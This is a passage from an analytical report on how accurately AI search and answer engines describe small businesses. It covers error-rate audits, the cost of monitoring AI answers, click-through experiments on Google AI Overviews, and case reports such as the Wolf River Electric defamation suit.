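| Empirank (PPC Land) | An OpenAI model with search, August 2026 | Public evidence, with AI agents as quality control | 1.9% of 1,257 claims wrong; 11% of 182 firms had at least one wrong claim |
| Searchable, London (Lagonsin) | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, reported June 2026 | LinkedIn and the company register | 50% of small firms and 32% of large ones had at least one false fact |
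| Searchable, high street (Retail Focus) | The same three, 2026 | Retailers' verified details | 1 in 16 answers false; 64% of retailers had at least one false fact |
| Insites | ChatGPT and Perplexity | Google Business Profile | ChatGPT found 94% of 10,000 US firms and Perplexity 93%; all details matched for 56% and 48% of those found |
| Seer Interactive | Six engines, May and June 2026 | Its own records | 2.8% of 28,123 answers wrong; 31% gave no answer |

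Much of the spread in error rates comes from whether they are calculated per claim or per firm. Empirank tested about seven claims per firm. If each claim has a 1.9% chance of being wrong, about one firm in eight will have at least one wrong claim, which is close to the one in nine that Empirank found. An engine that makes more claims about a firm is more likely to get at least one wrong. Empirank could neither confirm nor refute 479 claims, 38% of the total, using public evidence, though the firms' owners could presumably have settled most of them quickly.

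The largest figures call for the most caution. Insites counted a wrong phone number for 30% of the firms that ChatGPT found, but admits that some were call-tracking numbers that still reach the firm, and that some Google profiles were themselves out of date. Searchable reported that engines described 93% of London firms inaccurately, but it counted missing facts as well as false ones. The weakest categories included company size and founding year, which customers don't need for everyday purchases.

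All four testers gain if firms worry about AI answers, so the low error rates that Empirank and Seer published are somewhat easier to believe. The measure closest to the worked example's is the share of firms with at least one wrong claim. Empirank put it at 11%, near the one in ten assumed there. That result is a single snapshot of one model, and Empirank found errors it rated as severe for only five of the 182 firms.

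### Why a bakery is different from a benchmark question

The price of a sourdough loaf may change twice a year and appear on one page, while the year a museum opened stays the same and may appear on several websites. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* tests the effect of change directly, using 50 questions put to 15 AI assistants in German and English in July 2026. Forty-four questions concerned public facts that had recently changed, such as prices, tax rates and office-holders, and six concerned facts that had not.

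The assistants made no errors on the six unchanged facts but gave 242 wrong or outdated answers on the facts that had changed. The article reports this as 16% of all 1,500 answers, but it is 18% of the answers about changed facts. Mistral's assistant, for example, gave the 2026 price of Germany's national transit pass as €49, when it had risen to €63. Out of 100 answers each, Claude had no errors, ChatGPT had 8, Google's AI Mode had 20 and Microsoft's Copilot had 52. Only one person scored the answers, and six unchanged facts are few, but the pattern makes sense because old pages outnumber new ones for some time after a price goes up. Engines that miss changes reported in national newspapers are unlikely to do better on a bakery's new price list.

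Small firms also have less information online for an engine to find. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, search made a large difference for doctors and nursing homes, whose web presence is scattered, but little for hospitals and large advisory firms. They suggest web coverage as a likely explanation, but did not measure it. Searchable's London test is consistent with this explanation. According to Lagonsin, engines confused small firms with others in 4% of answers and large firms in 0.7%.

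Empirank's low error rate may not apply to the least documented firms, because it tested only businesses that the model recommended. In Bali, 86% of venues never appeared in any recommendation. Venues with a website had roughly twice the odds of appearing, and those with a listed price had about one and a half times the odds, after Pitenin adjusted for other factors. A bakery with no website is therefore unlikely to be in a sample like Empirank's.

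However, SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, while "What time does the bakery close?" is easy for an engine that searches the web and finds a clear page. Empirank confirmed 99.5% of claims about a business's identity. Answers about a small firm with a plain, current website and an unusual name may well be right more than nine times in ten. The firms most exposed to errors are those that have just changed something, share a name with another business or have little about them online.

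### How much answers vary

An owner who wants to know what customers read has to deal with answers that change from one query to the next. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a marketing research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers, tested this in 2026 with requests for brand and product recommendations. Six hundred volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in total. Two runs of the same prompt had less than a 1 in 100 chance of producing the same list of brands, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it in the same order.

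Requiring identical lists is a strict test because one changed name out of ten counts as a failure. Pitenin measured overlap instead, dividing the number of venues two answers share by the total number of different venues they name. Two lists of five that share two names score 2/8, or 0.25. Repeats of the same question scored between 0.22 for Claude and 0.45 for Gemini, so two lists of five would typically have two or three names in common. Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered every engine's score, with Perplexity's falling from 0.40 to 0.19. Answers two weeks apart differed no more than answers from the same week, so the variation was mostly chance. Pitenin concludes that "single-shot visibility checks measure noise".

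Both studies measured which names appear, but an engine could change its list of bakeries daily and still give the same phone number for each. Evidence on how often a particular false fact recurs is mostly anecdotal. In Search Engine World's test, ChatGPT gave the current German tax rate on restaurant meals when asked in German and an old one when asked in English. According to the Times report, Google may also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. Two answers on the same results page can also conflict. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When an overview appeared with a featured snippet, the older box that displays a passage from one website, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

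### How many times a firm would have to ask

Suppose an engine gives the wrong closing time in a share *p* of its answers, and each answer is an independent draw. The chance that none of *n* answers contains the error is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, this must be 0.05 or less, which requires at least *ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)* queries. An error in 20% of answers therefore takes 14 queries to detect with that probability, and an error in 5% of answers takes 59.

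Those numbers are for one question on one engine. The table multiplies them by the ten questions and three engines in the earlier example, at two minutes per query.

| Share of answers with the error | Queries per question and engine | Ten questions, three engines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30 | 1 hour |
| 50% | 5 | 150 | 5 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 420 | 14 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 1,770 | 59 hours |

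At $23 an hour, the 14-hour round costs $322, which is more than the allowance for a year of monitoring in the worked example. The 59-hour round costs about $1,360. An owner who spends an hour a week asks each question once per engine each week, so reaching 95% takes 14 weeks for the first kind of error and more than a year for the second.

If customers also ask that engine the same question 200 times a year, about 11 of them will have received the wrong answer by the time the owner has a 95% chance of having found the error. The number is about the same for both errors because the rarer one takes longer to find but misleads fewer people each week. An owner with one hour therefore has a reason to worry less about rare errors.

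Errors in real answers are not independent of one another, however. Searchable's London test had 81 answers per firm, and about 5% of the answers about small firms were fabricated. If the fabrications had fallen at random, 98% of the small firms would have had at least one. Only half did, so the fabrications must have clustered in particular firms or questions.

When errors cluster, the calculated number of queries needed to find one can be too high or too low. If an engine's index holds last year's hours, every answer may be wrong, and one query will then find the error. But if the engine is wrong only when a customer mentions Sunday, as one in five does, the error appears in 20% of answers, and an owner who types "When is the bakery open?" 14 times will never see it. Fourteen queries in the different wordings that customers use would probably catch it, but those wordings are hard to guess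 for someone who already knows the answer.

A clean audit result also goes out of date, since a new model may give a different answer based on the same page. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between Oumi's two rounds of tests and launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026.

### What monitoring costs in practice

Ibrahim and Zaki give the firmest figure for the price of automated queries. They paid $163 in fees for about 2,000 answers with web search, or 8 cents each. The same prompts without search cost $20. OpenAI bills for each search, and the model ran five to seven per answer. At 8 cents each, the 420 queries in the table would cost about $34 and the 1,770 about $142.

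A $34 round could be worth paying for at a small firm, since a year of monitoring saved the firm in the worked example $60 on average. With only one round a year, though, an error that appeared the week after might last until the following year. Somebody also has to write the program, and a person or another model has to compare 420 answers with the facts. The paid interface may give different answers from the consumer app, and it does not cover AI Overviews, which have the largest audience. Xu and colleagues had to collect those with automated browsers, as did Oumi, which also used software designed to get past Google's bot detection.

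Most tools sold for this work report whether and how often an AI engine mentions a firm, so the owner still has to read the answers and judge whether they are true, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong*. In August 2026, the advertising trade body IAB found that more than 20 vendors sell such tools and that their results for the same brand disagree. PPC Land reports this finding and also that only 16% of brands systematically track their visibility in AI answers, but it gives no separate figure for small firms. Insites offers a free check, presumably to attract buyers for its paid product. For the firm in the worked example, a tool that caught six errors in ten would be worth about $5 a month, and one that caught all of them would be worth a little over $8.

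Marketing copy tends to overstate how often AI tools get business details wrong and understate the work of checking them. PushLeads' *How to Fix Business Info in AI Search Results* cites Search Engine Journal for the claim that AI tools get details wrong "in nearly half of local business answers", but the figure in Search Engine Journal's July article is one answer in 16. The claim may come from the share of small London firms with at least one false fact, which is half. PushLeads also promises that a 15-minute audit of six data points can find and fix the errors. At two minutes a query, asking one engine about each point once takes 12 minutes, which leaves three for corrections.

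Seer's audit of itself gives an idea of what thorough monitoring involves. The agency tracked 1,562 prompts on six engines for five weeks and found, among other errors, 223 answers that listed an office it had closed. The project began when Seer, despite working in search, discovered only by chance that engines were describing its staff turnover as high because of one client's review from 2018.

A bakery can do a small part of this by hand. Search Engine Journal suggests asking AI Overviews, AI Mode, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity a fixed list of customer questions several times, without saved history, and logging the answers. It would prioritize errors that stop a visit, such as wrong hours or a report that the shop has closed. Asking three such questions on five engines takes half an hour. One pass has a 90% chance of catching an error that appears in 90% of answers, but will usually miss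 one that appears in 5%. Search Engine World's results suggest checking in the weeks after a change of price or hours. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how much time owners spend on this, so the hour a week used here is an assumption.

Firms have to sample AI answers because they cannot see the ones their customers get. The engine's operator can see them, and a single notice to the owner about a disputed closing time could replace hundreds of queries. Search Engine Journal finds that the major consumer services generally offer no such alert. Google puts a feedback link on each overview, but someone has to notice the error before using it.

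## Experiments and traffic data on what customers do

A customer usually sees a false answer before the firm does. The customer might catch the error by checking the answer, or by opening the firm's page for some other reason and finding different information there. Experiments show that people often accept wrong AI answers, though few of these experiments involve shopping. Traffic studies give stronger evidence that people visit fewer websites when an AI answer appears. No published study seems to have measured either behaviour for questions about a local firm's hours or prices.

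### Whether people check the answer

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that links to sources made people trust AI answers more, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones did. A representative sample of 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The nine queries covered public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

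Participants who had links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw an AI answer without them. So links led some people to look further, although an answer without links also gives people less to click. But if many participants had followed the bad links and minded what they found, they should have trusted those answers less. The effect varied by topic and was statistically significant for three of the nine queries. It was not significant for the question about vaccines, which is probably the closest to looking up a shop's hours. Li and Aral warn that results may differ for everyday tasks such as product search.

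They also tested highlighting the parts of an answer where the AI had low confidence. This reduced trust, as did a version that also marked the high-confidence parts. A baker would want a wrong closing time marked as uncertain, but a company that wants people to believe its AI's answers has little reason to mark it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies relevant to AI advisors offered by organizations, such as a company's service chatbot. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only six examined checking, so much of the evidence on checking is indirect. If a participant accepts a wrong answer, the researcher infers that the participant either did not check it or checked it badly.

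General warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to add, but their effects were the weakest and most mixed in the review. In a randomized trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. A permanent disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, but it generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. A baker gains little if a warning makes customers doubt correct opening hours as well as wrong ones.

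More specific warnings look more promising. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, people detected more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. For local search, such a notice might warn that prices and holiday hours are often out of date, but none of the 18 studies tested anything like it.

The review suggests that links have a different effect from the one Li and Aral found. It describes a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. But Li and Aral measured how far people trusted answers to mostly disputed questions, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers to questions with an objective answer, where opening a source could reveal the error.

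Whether a link helps therefore depends on the page it leads to. If an overview says that the bakery opens on Sundays and links to the bakery's own page, a customer who reads two lines there will learn that it does so only from April to September. A customer who follows a link to the food blogger's three-year-old review would find the same wrong price that the overview gave.

An AI-written explanation may be worse than no help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to use the full source text, selected passages or an AI explanation to judge information that an AI had extracted from documents. The explanations let participants judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

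Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A page of ordinary links can provide a similar cue when two sites list different closing times, but AI answers probably do so less often. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, found less variety in AI results than in traditional ones for every category of information.

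In the reviewed study closest to ordinary shopping, people chose a car using either traditional search or an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong product information. People found the AI tool more satisfying even when they made less accurate decisions with it. In another study, 77 people used a chatbot with planted errors for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The users who relied on it most copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a false statement after hesitating over it.

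Customers may check more than these participants did, because someone about to drive twenty minutes for bread has more to lose than someone taking part in a study. They may also check less, because nobody has asked them to think about the answer's accuracy.

### Whether people still open a website

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, reported that 8% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate among users who saw no summary (Fortune, 2025). Google disputed the method and the choice of queries. The comparison has a weakness, because Google decides which searches get a summary. People asking when a museum opened may click less than people looking for shoes, whether or not a summary appears.

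Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by changing the page themselves. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google's page as usual, and the other 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. In both the control group and the group without overviews, over 95% noticed no change or were unsure.

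*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised results that an overview, when it appeared, reduced organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites) by 39.8%. It also increased zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 34.5%.

PPC Land reports the averages behind these percentages, from 68,089 searches. People made 0.62 organic clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.37 with it shown. The share of searches that ended without an organic click was 54% with the overview hidden and 73% with it shown. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Clicks then fell among people who got their overviews back and rose among those who lost them, according to Search Engine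 Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

Across all searches the loss is smaller, since only 41% triggered an overview. A loss of 0.25 clicks on each of those searches averages out to about 0.10 clicks per search overall. The control group made 0.53 clicks per search and would have made about 0.63 without overviews, so overviews reduced clicks by roughly 16%.

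The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people open a cited page. Agarwal and Sen write that links inside the overviews brought about 8% of all clicks. With 53 clicks and 41 overviews per 100 searches, that is at most about ten clicks on cited links per 100 overviews. Some of those people will have clicked to read more rather than to check the answer.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. But Google chose the positions, so the lower overviews may have appeared for different kinds of searches.

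Google says that overviews mainly remove low-value visits, in which people click and quickly leave. In the experiment, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and people returned to the results page after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab. Neither figure differed significantly between the groups, so the visits that overviews prevented seem to have been about as good as the rest. Even a visit of under ten seconds can be useful for a bakery, because someone can read the opening hours in that time.

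Hiding the overviews did not change how people rated their searches, the quality of the information or the ease of finding it. But Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people rated their experience only after two weeks, so the survey could have missed small gains in convenience. The ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, as the car experiment showed.

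People sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, about a third fewer than the control group, and were much less satisfied. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in that group dropped out or got around the extension. It may still be relevant to what people see now, because Google has combined AI Overviews and AI Mode since the experiment.

### The evidence from Wikipedia and ChatGPT

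Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect of AI Overviews on Wikipedia. Overviews became a default part of US search in May 2024, but the European countries where most readers of German and French Wikipedia live did not get them by default that year. They compared search visits to English articles with search visits to the same articles in German or French, from December 2023 to December 2024. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in visits to the German or French articles from the change in visits to the English ones.

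Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compare search traffic to about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German. Monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards, a drop of 15.7%. Even without overviews, visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. The English articles kept 84.3% of their traffic and the German ones 89.2%, a ratio of 94.5%, so English traffic fell by about 5.5% relative to German. Their estimate is 5.45%, and their comparison with French gives 4.82%. They put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

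The design assumes that, without overviews, English traffic would have followed the same path as German and French traffic. The series moved together before May 2024. But if English speakers took up chatbots faster that year, for example, the estimated effect of overviews would wrongly include some of the effect of chatbots. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids this weakness because it randomized who saw the overviews.

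The main evidence on ChatGPT comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, against 31.1% of 61.7 million Google queries. The gap was 29 percentage points when they compared the two services within the same household and adjusted for the week. Over ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to another site, compared with 10% for Google.

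A ChatGPT session can contain several questions, so the rate per question is probably lower than 5.4%. But if a customer reads about a bakery in ChatGPT and then types its name into Google, the visit is counted as a Google referral, not a ChatGPT one.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Fortune | Google users who saw an AI summary and users who did not | 8% clicked a traditional link, half the rate without a summary |
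| Agarwal | Searches that trigger an overview, with the overview visible or hidden at random | 39.8% fewer organic clicks |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Search visits to English Wikipedia and to its German and French editions | 5.45% and 4.82% less traffic |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions and Google queries | A visit in 5.4% and 31.1% |

Much of the gap between the 39.8% and the 5.45% comes from how many of the counted searches had an overview. Agarwal and Sen's main figure covers only searches that triggered an overview, while the Wikipedia figure averages over all search visits, including those from countries without overviews. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, US traffic would have fallen by about 14% relative to German Wikipedia's traffic, which is close to the 16% fall across all searches in the experiment.

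The match is partly luck. Google was extending overviews to other countries during 2024, so some of the loss probably occurred outside the United States, which would make 14% too high. Overviews may also have appeared on fewer searches then than in 2026. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that people who volunteer for a browser experiment may be more active and knowledgeable than most, and that Wikipedia may have lost less than other sites.

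Estimates can also change between versions of a paper. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues cited a fall of about 15% in English Wikipedia traffic, apparently from an earlier version of the same study. Agarwal and Sen's result changed less, from 38% in the April draft to 39.8% in June.

The ChatGPT figures describe how people use two services, not how many visits websites lost because ChatGPT exists. To get closer to that, Shi and colleagues studied what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account in February 2025. They compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more afterwards, but the researchers detected no overall change in their use of conventional search. Among those that had searched least before, conventional searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%.

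### From publishers to bakeries and plumbers

Earlier research found that news aggregators, which display headlines and link to the articles, helped publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarize two cases. When Associated Press stories disappeared from Google News, other publishers lost traffic. Spanish publishers also lost traffic when Google News closed in Spain. Readers who saw a headline still had to open the newspaper's page to read the story. An AI Overview can show them the information itself, so they may have no reason to click.

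By this reasoning, a bakery is closer to the newspaper on Google News than to Wikipedia, because an answer cannot replace its bread. If someone with a burst pipe calls a plumber whose number appears in an overview, the plumber gains a job from a zero-click search. Losing 40% of clicks can directly cost a publisher money, but a plumber or baker with the same loss could have more customers or fewer, depending on which firms appear in the answers and whether the details are right.

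The revised experiment supports this distinction only weakly. It found a large effect for informational searches but no detectable effect for navigational searches, in which people look for a particular site, or transactional searches, in which they want to buy or do something. Search Engine Journal reports that overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones. Transactional searches made up 12% of the total, so the finding for them is based on roughly 500 searches with an overview, split between two groups. A sample of that size could miss a substantial effect.

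It's also unclear which category a question about a bakery belongs to. Searching for the bakery's name to reach its site is navigational, but "Is the bakery open on Sunday?" looks informational. In an earlier set of 11,372 queries that Li and Aral ran in seven countries, AI answers appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of navigational searches. Customers who ask about a detail the engine can get wrong may therefore be the most likely to get an AI answer.

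The worked example assumed that customers ask 200 questions a year about each firm. Suppose 200 customers each ask Google once about the bakery's Sunday hours and behave like the people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If Google shows an overview, 54 of them (27%) would open a website, compared with 92 (46%) if it doesn't. If the overview gives the wrong hours all year, 38 more customers go without seeing a page that might have corrected the error. Some of the 38 would have opened a review site with the same wrong hours, so fewer than 38 lose a real chance of correction. If the overview is right, the bakery loses 38 website visits and probably no sales.

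Evidence on sales comes mostly from large online shops. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) analysed 973 shopping sites from August 2024, when ChatGPT began to link to online shops, to July 2025. ChatGPT sent them less than 0.2% of their traffic, and Google's unpaid results sent about 200 times as much.

Visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than visitors from most other channels. After adjusting for the site, device and month, the odds that a visit ended in a purchase were 13% higher for unpaid search than for ChatGPT, and 53% lower for social media advertisements than for ChatGPT. In the last six months of the data, before any adjustment, ChatGPT visits brought in an average of $1.47 each, compared with $1.82 for visits from unpaid search.

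Over those six months, ChatGPT visits produced $6.1 million of the sites' $11.5 billion in revenue, or 0.05%. For a firm with annual sales of $200,000, the same share would be about $100 a year, far less than the $1,200 it would cost the owner to monitor answers for an hour a week. But the comparison almost certainly understates what ChatGPT is worth to a firm today, because its search service has grown a great deal since July 2025. The study also credits each sale to the last link the customer clicked, so a sale that began in ChatGPT and ended with a Google search counts as Google's.

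Kaiser and Schulze's sample also differs from a bakery in that the average site took in about $486,000 a week, and no site's data include customers who walk into a shop. ChatGPT did best for complicated purchases, where its visitors were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search. This is weak evidence that a kitchen fitter has more to gain from AI referrals than a baker, and more to lose from a false answer. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data, but according to the paper the company had no role in the analysis.

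In Shi and colleagues' data, sites that earn money from transactions received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. The data also show that after the February 2025 expansion, visits from conventional search to brands' own sites fell by about 27% in the households that gained access. This result was significant only at the 10% level, and with a different statistical method it could have been zero. If the fall is real, people may have got product information from ChatGPT instead of the maker, but the fall does not show that they bought less.

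The research closest to local trade comes from platforms that sell things themselves. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of Meituan, a Chinese app for food delivery and local services, which found that AI-generated search increased purchases. Another study found that an AI assistant on a travel platform led to fewer bookings if it reasoned before answering than if it did not. Both platforms get current prices and availability from their sellers, whereas a general answer engine may have to rely on an old web page.

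Smaller sites may also fare worse than larger ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite evidence that people browse smaller websites less after they start using chatbots. Sen told Seufert that smaller publishers might lose the most, but the experiment had too few participants to test this.

### What unchanged ad clicks mean for a firm

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked 0.02 ads per search on searches that triggered an overview, whether or not they saw the overview. Clicks on unpaid links fell, so ads made up about 5% of clicks with the overview, compared with 3% without it. So overviews reduce clicks on a firm's unpaid links but seem to have little effect on clicks on its ads.

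This could push firms towards advertising. Suppose a plumber used to get 100 visits a month from free links on searches that now have an overview. At the rate in the experiment, about 40 of those visits would disappear. Buying 40 clicks at an invented price of $5 each would cost $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The plumber would be wasting that money if the missing visitors had read the correct phone number in the overview and called anyway. If the overview gave the wrong number, the plumber would be paying the search company that made the mistake for a chance to correct it.

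An ad can also carry a correction, such as "Closed Sundays until April". Advertisers usually pay for search ads by the click, so the bakery would pay nothing if a customer read the line and stayed home without clicking. But the owner would have to know about the error first, and could then report it for free.

Overviews appear mostly on searches where people rarely click ads anyway, so the experiment does not show that firms now have to advertise. On searches without an overview, people clicked 0.05 or 0.06 ads per search, more than twice as many as on searches with one. A plumber who depends on searches such as "emergency plumber near me" may see little change if overviews seldom appear there.

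The finding is also not precise enough to rule out a modest change. Each group made about 14,000 searches that triggered an overview, which at 0.02 ad clicks per search is about 280 ad clicks. By a rough calculation, a difference of less than about a sixth would be hard to tell from chance. The real threshold is probably higher, since one person's searches tend to resemble each other. Agarwal and Sen say that detecting smaller effects on ad clicks might require a larger study. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to their registration of the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

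Other evidence on ads is mixed. PPC Land reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click rate for ads on searches with overviews fell 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. Seer compared two periods for 42 client organizations, so other changes to Google's page or to the ads could explain part of the fall. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people who had started using AI chatbots moved their questions to the chatbot but still used Google to find particular sites. The number of search ads they saw held steady.

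Click counts also don't measure ad prices. If many firms lost free visits and bid for the same ads to replace them, the price of each click could rise while the number of clicks stayed the same. The search engine would then earn more while sending people to fewer free links. Agarwal and Sen's experiment could not detect this, because hiding overviews from a few hundred people for two weeks would not change what advertisers bid. To measure it, researchers would need Google's ad prices for similar searches with and without overviews, and the ad spending of the firms that lost free visits.

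## Case reports of false answers and misled customers

Case reports record what happened at a handful of firms when customers believed a false answer, which click counts can't show. In most of these cases, the firm learned of the error from customers, and its staff then dealt with the consequences. The best-documented case, Wolf River Electric, is also the least typical. The firm is not a small producer, since it has about 200 employees, according to *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), and its own lawyer.

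### A lawsuit that never existed

Wolf River, based in Isanti, Minnesota, sells and installs solar panels. According to its complaint against Google, published with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees discovered around 2 September 2024 that Google was telling searchers the state's attorney general had sued the firm. One AI Overview described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

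The attorney general had sued other companies, including solar sales companies and lenders in April 2022 and four large solar lenders in March 2024. The overview linked to four sources. According to Wolf River, a press release from the attorney general and a radio station's article never mention the firm, and a customer review doesn't mention a lawsuit. The fourth source, a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees, mentions Wolf River because a homeowner had contacted the firm after hearing its radio advertisements.

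This looks like entity conflation. The model probably connected the firm to a lawsuit because a page about the lawsuit contained the firm's name. But the Star Tribune article can't explain the claim, because it appeared on 8 November 2024, two months after employees had seen the claim.

The details varied from search to search. In one version the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022, and in another in March 2024. A third implied that the firm was among those whose court judgments had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Every search reproduced in the complaint includes the word "lawsuit" or "sued", but people could reach the claim without already suspecting a lawsuit, because Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the firm's name. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so worried customers who looked for the lawsuit may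 have made the suggestion more likely to appear for others.

According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the sales staff learned of the problem after noticing an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024 and asking the former customers why. The customers said they had read on Google that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the attorney general.

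Wolf River first tried to correct the answers by reporting the error through Google's feedback feature, and it also wrote to its customers, according to North Star Stories' *A Minnesota company takes on the internet's biggest search engine*. Its chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, said the false claim kept returning when the search phrase changed. Checking for it took repeated work, and four of the results pages attached to the complaint come from one evening, 5 March 2025, between 7.36 and 8.51.

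By then the claim had spread beyond Google. In February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and the post later appeared in Google's results for the firm. Marchenko told the Times that competitors were repeating the claim to potential clients. Some overviews also included advice to contact the attorney general's office, and Wolf River Electric says several customers filed complaints there. A correction by Google would not have removed the Reddit post or the complaints, or stopped competitors from repeating the claim.

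Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025, six months after finding the error. José Castañeda, a Google spokesman, told the Times that mistakes can happen with new technology and that Google "acted quickly to fix it" once it found out. But The Star reports that in November 2025, 14 months after Wolf River found the error, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced an answer containing the false claim about a lawsuit. In its formal answer to the suit, Google denied the claims and argued, among other defences, that Wolf River had failed to limit its own losses.

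### What Wolf River claims to have lost

The complaint itemizes losses from nine days in March 2025. A homeowner cancelled a $39,680 solar system after googling the firm, and another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third customer told the firm about the supposed lawsuit and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive said it was false. A non-profit withdrew from solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". These losses total roughly $390,000.

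Wolf River's total claims are far larger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter in which the firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June 2025 the firm estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested any of these figures.

The itemized contracts are good evidence that some customers believed the claim and acted on it, since they gave their reasons at the time. It is much harder to check whether such losses add up to $24.7 million. At $39,680 each, that would be about 620 home systems. Marchenko told North Star Stories that the firm installs around 2,000 a year and that cancellations had reached 50%, but he gave no earlier rate for comparison. A useful estimate would also need the cancellation rates of other Minnesota solar firms over the same months, because genuine lawsuits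 against solar companies could have made customers nervous about the whole trade. Some overviews also mentioned customer complaints about roof damage and sales pressure, which may have put people off whether or not they believed the lawsuit claim. Contract prices also overstate lost profit, because a firm that loses an installation doesn't have to buy the panels.

Google transferred the suit to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for the transfer, which was 30 days after it received the letter claiming $24.7 million. By then the parties had gone ten months without a decision on whether Google must pay anything, and there still appears to be none. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes for The Volokh Conspiracy, considers the case stronger than earlier ones of its kind because the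 firm seems to have evidence of real losses.

Justin Nielsen, a founder of Wolf River, said the firm was also suing on behalf of local businesses that lacked the means to sue. A bakery, for example, could not easily do the same, because it has no in-house lawyer to draft a complaint and seldom has a signed contract to show what a misled customer was worth.

### Two restaurants with smaller errors

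On the weekend of 18 and 19 July 2026, Google displayed an AI Overview with the false claim that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good on 31 July. Someone sent the owner, Amanda Herrfort, a screenshot. Google had confused her business with a bakery of the same name in Illinois that was closing, according to PPC Land, citing a report by CBC News.

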